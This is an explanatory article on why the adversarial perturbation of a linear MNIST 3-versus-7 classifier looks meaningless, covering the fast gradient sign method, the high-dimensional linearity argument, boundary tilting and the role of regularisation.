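# Why the adversarial perturbation of a linear digit classifier looks meaningless, and what it shows about learned features

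## A digit classifier that is accurate and easily fooled

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) teaches the subject with a network that mistakes a picture of a pig for an airliner after a change too faint for a person to see. Researchers first noticed the effect in deep neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of calculation, and some blamed the networks' complexity.

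Much simpler models have the same weakness. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical method with a single layer of weights, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of ordinary test images wrong, but 99% wrong after the researchers added a fixed pattern of lighter and darker pixels to each image. People can still read the altered digits, and the researchers thought the pattern looked unrelated to 3s and 7s.

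A logistic regression can be written in one line of algebra, and that line gives the most damaging pattern exactly. It is harder to explain why the pattern looks as it does, and researchers have offered several explanations that do not fully agree.

### The images and the classifier

The digits come from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images that machine-learning researchers have used as a standard test since the 1990s. In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe how they built it from digits written by US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. They scaled each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box and placed it in a 28 by 28 pixel frame, with its centre of mass in the middle. They kept 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. No writer contributed to both sets, so the error rate on the test images measures how well a model classifies digits by people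 whose handwriting it was not trained on. According to *MNIST Dataset*, the 3s and 7s together make up 12,396 of the training images and 2,038 of the test images.

A classifier receives each image as a list of 784 numbers, one for each of the 28 × 28 pixels. The files store 0 for background and 255 for full ink, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The digits often appear on screen as white on black, with 0 shown as black and 1 as white. Nothing in the list marks which pixels are neighbours. If someone shuffled the 784 positions in the same way for every image, a logistic regression could separate the digits just as well, though no person could read them.

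Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, give the method in its general form. The model has one weight for each input and one further number, the bias. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and adds the bias, which gives a score:

z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b

Here x is the image, w is the weight vector (the list of 784 weights), and b is the bias. High scores stand for 3 and low scores for 7, though this choice is arbitrary. Ink on a pixel with a positive weight is therefore evidence for a 3, ink on a pixel with a negative weight is evidence for a 7, and ink on a pixel with a weight near zero hardly counts.

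The logistic function turns the score into a probability that the image is a 3:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of 5 gives 99.3%. Negative scores mirror these, so −5 gives 0.7%. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Raising the score by ten points, from −5 to 5, takes the classifier from near-certainty of one digit to near-certainty of the other.

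The model classifies an image as a "3" when the probability is above one half, which happens when the score is above zero. The images that score exactly zero form the decision boundary. If each possible image is a point in 784-dimensional space, this boundary is flat, like a straight line on a sheet of paper, and the weight vector is perpendicular to it. Moving an image parallel to the boundary doesn't change its score, while moving it along the weight vector changes the score more per unit of distance than moving it in any other direction.

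Training starts from some initial weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training images. The loss on one image is log(1 + e⁻ʸᶻ), where y is 1 for a 3 and −1 for a 7. It is close to zero when the model is confidently right and grows steadily as the model becomes confidently wrong. Mądry and colleagues stress that an average of this kind does not account for anyone who might tamper with the images. The average loss also has no term for how the weights should look.

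One can still view the 784 weights as an image. There is one weight per pixel, so they fit into a 28 × 28 grid, with mid-grey for zero, lighter shades for positive weights and darker shades for negative ones. This image shows the entire model except the bias. One might expect it to look like a pale 3 laid over a dark 7, or at least to have pale strokes where 3s have ink and 7s do not.

The guess is more reasonable because this model has low capacity and makes few errors on new images. Low capacity means that it can represent only a narrow range of functions, in this case a single flat boundary set by 785 adjustable numbers. It was trained on some 12,000 images, about 16 for each number, which leaves little room for memorising individual examples. The model therefore seems neither to have learned little nor to have stored the accidents of its training set, either of which would make odd-looking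 weights unsurprising. However, the ratio of parameters to images is only a rough guide, and Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, class most adversarial examples seen in practice as a kind of overfitting.

### The most damaging change

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace the 3 with a 7, so a fair test needs a limit on the change. Researchers set this limit with a norm, a rule that assigns a single size to a list of numbers, here the changes to each pixel. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value in the list. Limiting it to ε means that no pixel can change by more than ε, though every pixel can change by that much. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squares, or ordinary distance. A limit on it allows a few pixels to change a great deal if the others stay the same. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute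 values. The same change can look small in one norm and large in another. For example, changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an L∞ norm of 0.25, an L2 norm of 7 and an L1 norm of 196.

Take the L∞ limit, the one that Goodfellow and colleagues used, and call the change η. The new score is

w·(x + η) + b = (w·x + b) + w·η

The first part is the old score. The attacker controls only the second part, w·η, which is the sum of 784 products wᵢηᵢ. Each pixel has its own product and its own limit, so the attacker can deal with them one at a time. To push the score of a 3 down as far as possible, one should lower every pixel that has a positive weight by the full ε and raise every pixel that has a negative weight by the full ε. Each pixel then takes ε|wᵢ| off the score, and no permitted change to that pixel could take off more. In symbols, the worst perturbation of a 3 is

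η = −ε sign(w)

where sign(w) replaces each weight by +1 or −1. The total shift is −ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₇₈₄|), or ε times the L1 norm of the weights. For a 7 the attacker wants the score to rise, and adds the same pattern instead of subtracting it.

The formula for η does not include the image x, so the same pattern, with its sign reversed for the other digit, is the worst possible perturbation for every 3 and every 7 in the collection. The formula does not include the sizes of the weights either, so a pixel with a weight of 0.001 changes as much as a pixel with a weight of 1, although it has a thousandth of the effect on the classifier's score. The pixels change equally because of the choice of norm. Under an L2 limit, the worst perturbation is a scaled copy of the weight vector, so pixels with small weights hardly change.

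Goodfellow and colleagues generalised the rule to other models as the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The method moves every pixel by ε in the direction that its slope indicates:

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is the loss and ∇ₓJ its gradient with respect to the image. For logistic regression the gradient works out as −y σ(−yz) w. The factor σ(−yz) is always positive, so it has no effect on the sign, and what remains is −y sign(w), the same pattern that the pixel-by-pixel argument gave. The method is exact here for a change of any size. The slopes of the score are the weights, which are the same at every image, and the loss always rises as the score moves towards the wrong side.

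That guarantee does not hold for a deep network, because its slopes differ from one image to another. The gradient at the original image describes the loss only near that image, and the slopes may have changed by the time every pixel has moved by ε. Many networks are built from units that make them piecewise linear, so a step can start on one linear piece and end on another with quite different slopes. For this reason, Mądry and colleagues regard the single step as a rather weak attack on deep networks. They recommend projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, recalculates the slopes at each one, and resets any pixel that has moved more than ε back to that limit. The extra steps would not improve an attack on a logistic regression.

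A made-up example shows how strong the exact attack can be. Suppose all 784 weights are either 0.05 or −0.05, and ε is 0.25. Each pixel can then move the score by only 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, but all of them together can move it by 784 × 0.0125 = 9.8. A 3 that began with a score of 5, or 99.3% confidence, ends with a score of −4.8, and the model gives it a 0.8% chance of being a 3.

This sum ignores clipping, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. A background pixel already at 0 cannot get any darker, so clipping could roughly halve the attack's effect on these nearly black-and-white images.

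Random changes of the same size as the attack's barely affect the score. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.25, most of the small contributions cancel, and the score typically shifts by 0.0125 × √784 = 0.35. The 3 with a score of 5 would usually end up between 4.65 and 5.35, and the model would still assign the right answer a probability of about 99%. A person comparing the two speckled images might have trouble telling them apart. The attack shifts the score 28 times as much as the typical random change only because all its pixel changes push the score in the same direction.

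### The experiment with 3s and 7s

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the method to their trained model with ε = 0.25, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. On the standard test set, that would mean about 33 wrong answers before the attack and only about 20 right answers after it. The attack reversed nearly every answer, a much larger effect than reducing the model to guessing, which would have produced 50% errors. Four years later, Galloway and colleagues used the 99% error rate as their baseline and knew of no newer result for the same experiment.

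The attack moves every score towards the wrong side by the same amount, ε times the L1 norm of the weights. The model still classifies an image correctly only if its original score was on the correct side and further from zero than that amount. The 99% error rate at ε = 0.25 therefore means that only about 1% of test images had scores that far on the correct side. The model had already misclassified 1.6% of the images, and the rest were on the correct side by a smaller margin.

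Whether 0.25 is a small change is debatable. On MNIST it covers about 64 of the 255 grey levels and is easy to see. The same paper reports fooling GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Nobody can see such a change, and a slightly coarser camera would not have recorded it.

The authors therefore defended it as fair for a different reason. They argued that MNIST images are essentially binary, since each pixel roughly records "ink" or "no ink". A background pixel raised from 0 to 0.25 still looks like background, and an ink pixel lowered from 1 to 0.75 still looks like ink. A classifier ought to cope with changes inside a range of width 0.5, and people read the altered images easily. This argument is good for any one pixel but less conclusive for 784 pixels that all change together in a direction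 chosen for its effect, since many faint hints of a 7 might add up to some real evidence of one.

Figure 2 of the paper shows the experiment in four panels. The first shows the weight vector as an image. The second shows the optimal perturbation, which keeps only the signs of the weights, so every pixel takes one of two values. The third shows a sample of the unaltered 3s and 7s on which the model has a 1.6% error rate, and the fourth shows digits after the attack.

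The discussion started with the caption, where the authors wrote that even though the model has low capacity and fits well, the perturbation is "not readily recognizable to a human observer as having anything to do with" how 3s and 7s are related. They report no test with observers, so this is their own impression of one picture.

Part of the perturbation is easy to explain. Galloway and colleagues, who reprinted both the weights and their signs, point out a noisy border in the picture of the signs, roughly three to five pixels wide, where the weights are close to zero but not exactly zero. MNIST digits fill a 20-pixel box in a 28-pixel frame, which leaves a margin of about four mostly blank pixels on each side. Training does little to determine the weights of those pixels, but the sign rule still perturbs them at full strength. The middle of the picture, where the digits are, is more contentious.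 Galloway and colleagues argue that the perturbation does have a clear interpretation.

### Two separate puzzles

The experiment leaves two things to explain. The first is why the model is so easily fooled. It classifies 98.4% of unfamiliar handwritten digits correctly, so it has learned something true about 3s and 7s, yet a change that hardly affects a human reader flips nearly all its answers.

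Goodfellow and colleagues argue that low capacity does not make a model cautious. A linear score keeps growing as an image moves away from the boundary, so the model is most confident about images that resemble nothing it has seen. Other simple models can behave differently under attack. The same researchers tested a shallow radial basis function network, which gives confident answers only near certain stored points. On all ten digits, again at ε = 0.25, the network misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial images, with an average confidence of 1.2% in its wrong answers. A shallow linear classifier misclassified 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3% in its wrong answers.

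The other puzzle is why the perturbation looks meaningless. The perturbation is the sign of the weight vector, and the weight vector is nearly the whole model, so explaining this means working out what the model has learned. The weights separate 3s from 7s very well, but they don't look like the difference between a 3 and a 7, at least to the people who trained the model.

Explaining why the classifier is easy to fool may not explain why the perturbation looks meaningless. If the weights clearly showed a 3 and a 7, the classifier could still be easy to fool, but the attack would draw a faint 7 over each 3 and the pattern would be easy to understand. A classifier whose weights looked like static could also resist the attack, if the images scored far enough from zero compared with ε times the L1 norm of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, that small changes add up when an image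 has hundreds of pixels, mainly accounts for the vulnerability.

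## The first explanation: linear models add up many small changes

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a model can have adversarial examples simply because it adds up a great many inputs in a linear way. The researchers who first reported adversarial examples had suspected the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues' evidence included the shallow classifier that misclassified 99.9% of altered digits. It was a softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes by giving each digit its own weight vector. Each score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so nonlinearity can't explain why the scores are easy to change.

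### Many small changes

A classifier shouldn't treat two images differently if they differ at every pixel by less than the smallest step that an image file can record. The limit on this difference, ε, applies to each pixel separately, so it doesn't shrink when an image has more pixels.

The effect on the score does grow with the number of pixels. The worst perturbation shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which one can also write as

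ε × m × n

where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of pixels. With m = 0.05 and ε = 0.007, the shift for a 28 by 28 digit is 0.27, which would rarely change an answer. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the same m and ε give a shift of 53.

Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography". Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in an ordinary-looking picture, and here it is accidental because nobody designs a classifier to read hidden messages. A linear classifier's score depends only on how well an image lines up with its weights, so a faint pattern that lines up with them at every pixel can change the score more than a bold shape that doesn't. Suppose every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. A stroke of full ink across 100 pixels, half with positive weights and half with negative ones, adds nothing to the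 score. Changing all 784 pixels by only 0.02, each in the direction of its weight, adds 0.78.

On this account, the perturbation does not have to look like a 3 or a 7. People recognise digits by their strokes, which are large, connected areas of ink. The attack changes each pixel according to the sign of its weight, whether or not the pixel lies on a stroke. An unrecognisable pattern is therefore unsurprising, but the explanation would also hold for a recognisable one, because the shift in the classifier's output depends on the average size of the weights and not on their arrangement.

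Soon afterwards, Karpathy (2015) tried the idea on photographs in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*. Karpathy shrank 1.2 million images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a softmax regression on them. The model had 12.3 million weights, and its top prediction was correct only 3.0% of the time, against 0.1% for random guessing. To make the model label any picture a goldfish, Karpathy added a small fraction of the goldfish weights to the picture.

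Karpathy also varied the regularisation, here a penalty on large weights. Strong regularisation gave smooth weights and 1.6% accuracy, and the images that fooled the model looked noticeably different from the originals. Very weak regularisation gave noisy weights and 2.8% accuracy, and the fooling images were almost indistinguishable from the originals, although the model assigned them to the wrong class with 100% confidence. Both models were linear and had 12,288 inputs, so neither linearity nor the number of inputs can explain the difference. Both were also wrong more than 97% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose, and the experiment is now mostly of historical interest.

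Karpathy suggested that regularisation makes the weights smaller, so an attacker has to change the image more to move the score by a given amount. This can't be the whole reason, because smaller weights also make the original score smaller. Halving every weight and the bias halves both the score and the shift caused by an attack, so the model gives the same answers as before, with or without the attack. Regularisation must also have changed the relative sizes of the weights, and therefore the direction of the weight vector.

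### The score grows as well

Tanay and Griffin (2016) made a similar objection to the argument about the number of pixels in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The size of the shift means little unless it is compared with the score it has to overcome, w·x, which is also a sum over n pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as the image gets larger, both sums grow in proportion to n and their ratio stays the same.

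We can enlarge an image by replacing each pixel with a block of four identical pixels. If we adapt the classifier by giving all four pixels the old weight and multiplying the bias by four, the score and the largest shift that a perturbation of size ε can cause both quadruple. If we instead give each pixel a quarter of the old weight and keep the bias, the score and the shift stay the same. Either way, the same ε fools the new classifier on exactly the same images as the old one.

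Tanay and Griffin tested their objection on the 3s and 7s with a linear support vector machine, which, like logistic regression, learns one weight per pixel and draws a flat boundary. Training balances a wide margin between the two classes against a penalty for each training image that falls inside the margin or on the wrong side. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, which multiplied the number of pixels by 51, and added a little random noise to the images at both sizes. The model's error rate was 2.7% in both cases.

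They then measured how large a perturbation had to be to make each model misclassify 99% of the test digits. They used the L2 norm, partly because the L∞ norm is the same whether one corner pixel changes or every pixel changes by that amount, which doesn't match what people see. The required L2 norm was 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. When every pixel changes by the same amount, the L2 norm grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so a fair comparison divides the first figure by 28 and the second by 200. The typical change is then about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. If the shift had grown 51-fold while the score stayed the same, changes about a fiftieth as large would have been enough to make the model misclassify the large images.

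Interpolation adds pixels without adding detail, whereas a real high-resolution photograph has more of both. The test therefore rules out the number of pixels alone as a cause, but not the extra variety that often comes with more pixels. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, separated the two by comparing digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Both tasks have ten classes and inputs of nearly the same size (3,136 and 3,072 numbers). Neural networks trained on the photographs were far easier to fool. The researchers attributed this to the greater complexity of the photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are less alike.

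Shafahi and colleagues also proved that enlarging the digits by copying pixels makes no fundamental difference to how robust a classifier can be. Doubling the height and width doubles both the L2 perturbation that an attacker needs against the best possible classifier and the L2 norm of the image, so their ratio stays the same. Yet the networks they trained in the ordinary way became much easier to fool as the digits got larger. They attributed this to the training process, since more robust classifiers must exist.

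### Random weights and trained weights

Tanay and Griffin's objection depends on the score growing as fast as the shift. It does if the weights are aligned with the images, because most of the products wᵢxᵢ then have the same sign. If the weights are unrelated to the images, most of the products cancel, and the score grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, n. The attack's contributions never cancel, so in that case the shift grows faster than the score as n increases.

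Models usually start training in this second condition. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) works through the case of a single output connected directly to all the pixels. The starting weights are usually random, with a typical size proportional to 1/√n, which keeps the score at about the same size however many inputs there are. The worst shift, ε × m × n, then grows with √n, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had it growing with n. Going from 784 pixels to 40,000 would make such an untrained model about seven times easier to fool.

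Training may not remove the problem. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs by copying pixels, their networks still became more vulnerable in line with √n after ordinary training. Strong regularisation eventually broke this relationship, at about the point where accuracy began to fall. In a linear model, some of the initial randomness could survive because each training step adds multiples of the training images to the weight vector. If the pixels in a block are always identical, each step changes their weights by the same amount, so the initial random differences between those weights remain unless a penalty on the weights shrinks them.

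Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models*, described the same effect geometrically. Take the point (1, 1, …, 1), which as an image is completely white, and a plane through the origin whose weights are each 1 or −1 by the toss of a coin. The distance from the point to the plane is

|w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ| / √n

The sum of n coin tosses is typically about as large as √n, so dividing it by √n gives an average distance to the random plane of √(2/π), or about 0.8, which hardly depends on the number of dimensions. The best plane for this point has equal weights and lies √n away, which is 28 for a digit of 784 pixels and 200 for one of 40,000. Crossing the random plane takes a change of about 0.03 per pixel in the small image and 0.004 in the large one. Crossing the best plane takes a change of 1 per pixel at either size, enough to turn the white image black.

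A random plane therefore lies very close to the data, however far apart the classes are. Megyeri and colleagues suspected that a plane far from the data would be hard to find by training, even for easy problems. They tested this with logistic regression on two tasks. They measured robustness as the average distance from the images to the boundary, divided by √n to make different image sizes comparable.

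For the first task they rescaled the MNIST 3s and 7s to four sizes between 10 × 10 and 36 × 36 pixels, and increased the L2 penalty on the weights in proportion to n. With this adjustment, the robustness and accuracy curves were almost the same at all four sizes. The strength of the penalty had a large effect. Robustness was best with the strongest penalties they tried, while accuracy tended to fall as the penalty rose. Tuning the penalty for accuracy alone, as is usual, therefore produces a model that is easier to fool than it needs to be.

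For the second, artificial task, the researchers drew points from two round Gaussian clouds, one centred on (0, 0, …, 0) and the other on (1, 1, …, 1), with a standard deviation of 2 in every dimension. In 784 dimensions the centres are 28 apart, so the best plane passes 14 units, or seven standard deviations, from each centre and makes practically no errors. Training found this plane in most cases, but it had difficulty with weak regularisation in high dimensions, even when the researchers ran it until the improvements were tiny.

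This happens because a much worse plane classifies almost as well. Turning the best plane by 60 degrees about the midpoint between the clouds halves the average distance from the data to the plane, but the centres are still 3.5 standard deviations away and the plane misclassifies only about two points in 10,000. The loss is by then so close to zero that improving the plane further would barely reduce it. Megyeri and colleagues also saw this during training. Accuracy levelled off well before distance did on both tasks, and the gap was larger for the Gaussian clouds. On the digits with no regularisation, the distance peaked and then fell as the weights kept growing.

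### A limit set by the class averages

Better training can only help up to a point. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a limit that applies to every linear classifier, however one trains it. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and the bias is zero. The average L2 distance from the images to the boundary is then at most

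½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖₂ + 2MR

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average images of the two classes, M is the largest norm that an image can have, and R is the classifier's error rate. The formula is easiest to follow for a classifier that makes no errors. An image's distance from the boundary is the size of its score divided by the L2 norm of the weights. Averaged over both classes, this is half the difference between the class averages, measured along the weight vector. It is largest when the weight vector points straight from one average to the other, and it then equals half the distance between them.

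Two classes can have similar averages and still be easy to tell apart. Fawzi and colleagues constructed an example in which each image contains a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. The line can be in any position, so both classes average out to the same even grey and no linear classifier can use the line's direction. They then made every pixel slightly brighter in the images with vertical lines and slightly darker in the others. A linear classifier can now get every image right by adding up the brightness, but a tiny change in brightness can fool it. The most effective perturbation lightens or darkens the whole image evenly, with no trace of a line. It looks unrelated to the task, although it shows exactly what the classifier has learned.

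The team also trained a linear support vector machine to tell handwritten 4s from 5s. They shifted each digit slightly at random and scaled every image to an L2 norm of 1. The model misclassified 7.0% of the test images. The smallest perturbation that changed its answer had an average norm of 0.08, although the nearest image of the other digit was on average 0.72 away. Half the distance between the class averages was 0.14, so we should expect some weakness. The model's training error of 4.8% adds at least another 0.1 to the bound, so the bound is loose, at about three times the distance they measured.

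Fawzi and colleagues concluded that linear classifiers are too inflexible for such tasks. A support vector machine with a cubic boundary misclassified only 0.6% of the same digits, and the perturbations needed to fool it were three times as large as those for the linear classifier.

They also compared the attack with random noise. Noise had to reach a norm of 0.97, about 12 times that of the adversarial perturbation, before it changed the linear model's answer in more than 1% of trials. They proved that for linear classifiers this factor grows with the square root of the number of pixels. A random step in 784 dimensions typically moves only 1/28 of its length towards the boundary. About one step in 100 moves more than 2.33 times that far, which gives a factor of 28/2.33, or 12, in agreement with the experiment. More pixels therefore widen the gap between random noise and an attack, and this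 part of the dimension argument holds for any linear classifier. But the gap can widen because the model tolerates more noise, rather than because it is easier to attack. In the example with the lines, Fawzi and colleagues held the adversarial distance at 0.1 while the number of pixels rose to 2,500, and the model's tolerance of random noise grew to at least 15 times that distance.

### What linearity leaves open

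An attack on a correctly classified image succeeds once ε exceeds the ratio

|z| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The same rule holds in the L2 norm if one divides the score by the L2 norm of the weights instead. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that small adversarial perturbations are possible when the score is much smaller than the norm of the weights.

Linearity explains why such a simple formula is exact, but it does not make the ratio small. Tanay and Griffin constructed two classes of images on which a linear support vector machine has no adversarial examples. A large number of pixels does not make the ratio small by itself either. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) similarly finds that extra dimensions can make linear models that predict a number instead of a class more brittle or more robust, depending on how the norm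 of the weights changes. Extra pixels can also matter when each adds a little independent evidence about the class, but copied or interpolated pixels add no such evidence.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) credits Goodfellow and colleagues with the first theory to trace adversarial examples to linearity in high dimensions. It also notes that the number of pixels is fixed, so it cannot explain the difference between a fragile model and a robust one trained on the same images. For a linear classifier, that difference must come from the direction of the weight vector.

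## The second explanation: a tilted decision boundary

A flat boundary can separate two groups of images well and still run very close to almost every image in both. This happens when the boundary tilts along a direction in which the images hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin argued that such a tilt makes a linear classifier easy to fool, however many pixels the images have. The tilt also adds a pattern to the weight vector that need not resemble any part of a digit, which might explain why the perturbation looks meaningless.

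### An untilted boundary for comparison

Tanay and Griffin measured tilt against the nearest centroid classifier, which averages the training images of each class and assigns a new image to the class whose average is closer. If μ₃ is the average 3 and μ₇ the average 7, an image x is closer to μ₃ when

(μ₃ − μ₇)·x > ½(‖μ₃‖² − ‖μ₇‖²)

This is a linear rule whose weight vector is μ₃ − μ₇, the average 3 minus the average 7. Displayed as an image, the weights look much like the pale 3 over a dark 7 that one might expect a trained model to learn.

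They chose this classifier because of what happens to mirror images. To find the mirror image of x, one goes straight from x to the boundary and then the same distance again on the other side:

m(x) = x − 2d(x)ŵ

Here ŵ is the weight vector scaled to a length of 1, and d(x) is the signed distance from x to the boundary, negative on the side of the 7s. The mirror image m(x) has the opposite score, so a model that is 95% confident that x is a 3 is 95% confident that m(x) is a 7. If people also see a 7, the model has made no mistake. Tanay and Griffin therefore proposed a strict condition: a boundary has no adversarial examples if mirroring turns each class into the other.

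If mirroring across a boundary turns the 3s into the 7s, it must also turn the average 3 into the average 7. Only the nearest centroid boundary does that, and even it may not turn every 3 into a 7. Mirroring any 3 across it adds a multiple of the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, so a slanted or unusually wide 3 may not end up looking like a 7 that anyone would write. Tanay and Griffin nevertheless treated the nearest centroid classifier as the one with the weakest adversarial examples.

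### Adversarial strength as an angle

For other boundaries, they defined the strength of the adversarial examples by following the average 3 to its mirror image and measuring how far that point is from each class average:

strength = arctan( ‖μ₇ − m(μ₃)‖ / ‖μ₃ − m(μ₃)‖ )

The strength is zero if the mirror image of the average 3 is the average 7. It approaches a right angle as the mirror image approaches the average 3, because a tiny change is then enough to reverse the score.

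When the boundary passes midway between the two averages, the strength equals the deviation angle δ, the angle between the classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest centroid classifier. The midpoint between the averages lies on the boundary, so mirroring a point doesn't change its distance from the midpoint. This means μ₃, μ₇ and m(μ₃) lie on a circle around the midpoint, with μ₃ and μ₇ at opposite ends of a diameter, so the triangle they form has a right angle at m(μ₃). The angle at μ₃ is δ, because one side runs along the classifier's weight vector and the other runs from average to average, the direction of the nearest centroid classifier's weight vector. The tangent of this angle is the ratio in the formula. If the boundary is closer to one average than to the other, the adversarial examples of the closer class are stronger.

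Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, also expressed the result as a distance. If the training set has equally many images of each class, their average distance from the boundary is

½‖μ₃ − μ₇‖ cos δ

with misclassified images counted as negative distances. Tilting thus multiplies the greatest possible average, half the distance between the class averages, by the cosine of the angle. The first few degrees make little difference and the last few make a great deal. A tilt of 45 degrees leaves 71% of the distance, 81 degrees leaves 16%, and 87 degrees leaves 5%.

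The bias has no effect on this average, because moving the boundary towards one class moves it away from the other. A boundary can therefore have a deviation angle of zero and still be in the wrong place. In the 2018 experiments, very strong regularisation produced such boundaries, with high error rates on pairs such as 1s and 8s.

### Tilting without losing accuracy

Suppose the images have low variance along a direction z, meaning that their values along it are almost the same. Giving z a large weight then adds almost the same number to every image's score, and the bias can cancel it. The classifications stay nearly the same, but the boundary has tilted, and an attacker can now change an image's score a lot by moving the image slightly along z.

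Tanay and Griffin worked out how many classifications change if the images follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary. Let v_z be the variance along z and v the variance along the rest of the weight vector. If the weight vector's lean towards z increases from θ₁ to θ₂, the share of images that change class is

(1/π) × [arctan(√(v_z/v) tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v) tan θ₁)]

If a cloud of points is round, turning a line through its centre reclassifies a fraction of the points equal to the angle of the turn, in radians, divided by π. The factor √(v_z/v) adjusts for a cloud that is much flatter in one direction than in the other. Stretching the cloud in its flat direction until it is round turns a large angle between the two boundaries into a small one.

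In their example, v is 1 and v_z is 0.000001. When the lean increases from 10% to 90% of a right angle, or from 9 to 81 degrees, only 0.2% of the images change class. If z is at right angles to the difference between the class averages, the average distance to the boundary falls by a factor of 6.3 (cos 9° divided by cos 81°). An error rate measured on a few thousand test images could easily miss the few changes of class, and it doesn't measure distance to the boundary.

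Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, tilted a working classifier on purpose. They trained a logistic regression on the 3s and 7s and then looked for a flat direction with principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. They took the last of the 784 directions, u, and added a multiple of it to the weights:

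w′ = w + ku

If every image has the value zero along u, then w′·x = w·x and no score changes. But the norm of the weights grows with k, so the distance from each image to the boundary shrinks towards zero. The researchers made five classifiers with k between 0 and 100. All five misclassified 2.0% of the test images, but the change needed to turn a confident 3 into an equally confident 7 shrank as k increased.

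This direction lies mainly in the blank border of the image, so the attack doesn't need to change the digit. Most image datasets have no pixels that are always blank. The team therefore repeated the procedure on photographs of house numbers, using a four-layer neural network. They changed its first layer along 32 directions in which the photographs vary little. Accuracy stayed at 92.0%, while the median L2 norm of the perturbation needed to fool the network fell from 1.5 to 0.067.

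These experiments show that accuracy on ordinary images puts almost no limit on how fragile a classifier can be. They also complicate the idea that an adversarial perturbation reveals what a model has learned. As Tanay and colleagues pointed out, a model can classify real images by one set of features and be vulnerable to attack through another set that real images never activate. In the tilted classifiers, the perturbation consists mostly of u, which contributes nothing to telling 3s from 7s. But the researchers added u themselves, and ordinary training might never do so.

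### Why training tilts the boundary

Tanay and Griffin thought that boundaries tilt in practice because of overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training images that do not appear in new ones. They demonstrated this effect on artificial images of 100 × 100 pixels. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other.

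A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly. It gave pixels in the left half weights near zero and pixels in the right half about the same weight as each other, as the nearest centroid classifier does. Reflecting an image with a black right half across the decision boundary turns that half white, so this classifier has no adversarial examples, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

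The researchers then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise and kept the labels. Nothing in a noise image indicates its label, so even the best classifier would get about half of them wrong, for an overall error rate of about 2.5%. With regularisation, the machine misclassified 2.2% of the training images, and its deviation angle was 0.032 of a right angle, or about 3 degrees. Without regularisation, it fitted every training image, including the noise, and the angle rose to 0.97 of a right angle, or 87 degrees.

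According to the cosine formula, moving a typical image to the regularised machine's boundary means changing every pixel in the right half by nearly 0.5, which turns black or white into mid-grey. For the unregularised machine, the typical change is about 0.016 per pixel, or four of the 255 grey levels. Tanay and Griffin described the resulting perturbation as barely perceptible, fine-grained and impossible to interpret, much like the ones that fool deep networks.

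The attack pattern looks like noise because it contains the noise of particular training images. The weight vector of a support vector machine is always a weighted sum of training images. To fit some 500 images of pure noise, the sum has to include enough of each one to push its score to the required side. In 10,000 dimensions, the noise in one image hardly overlaps with the noise in another, so the sum can do this for all of them at once.

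*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* explains why regularisation prevents this. A strong L2 penalty keeps the norm of the weight vector small, which keeps all the scores close to zero. There the logistic loss is almost a straight line:

log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) ≈ 0.693 − z/2

where z is the score, counted as positive on the correct side. On a straight line, an extra unit of distance reduces the loss by the same amount for every image, however far it already is from the boundary. Training therefore maximises the average distance, and the boundary that does so is the untilted one.

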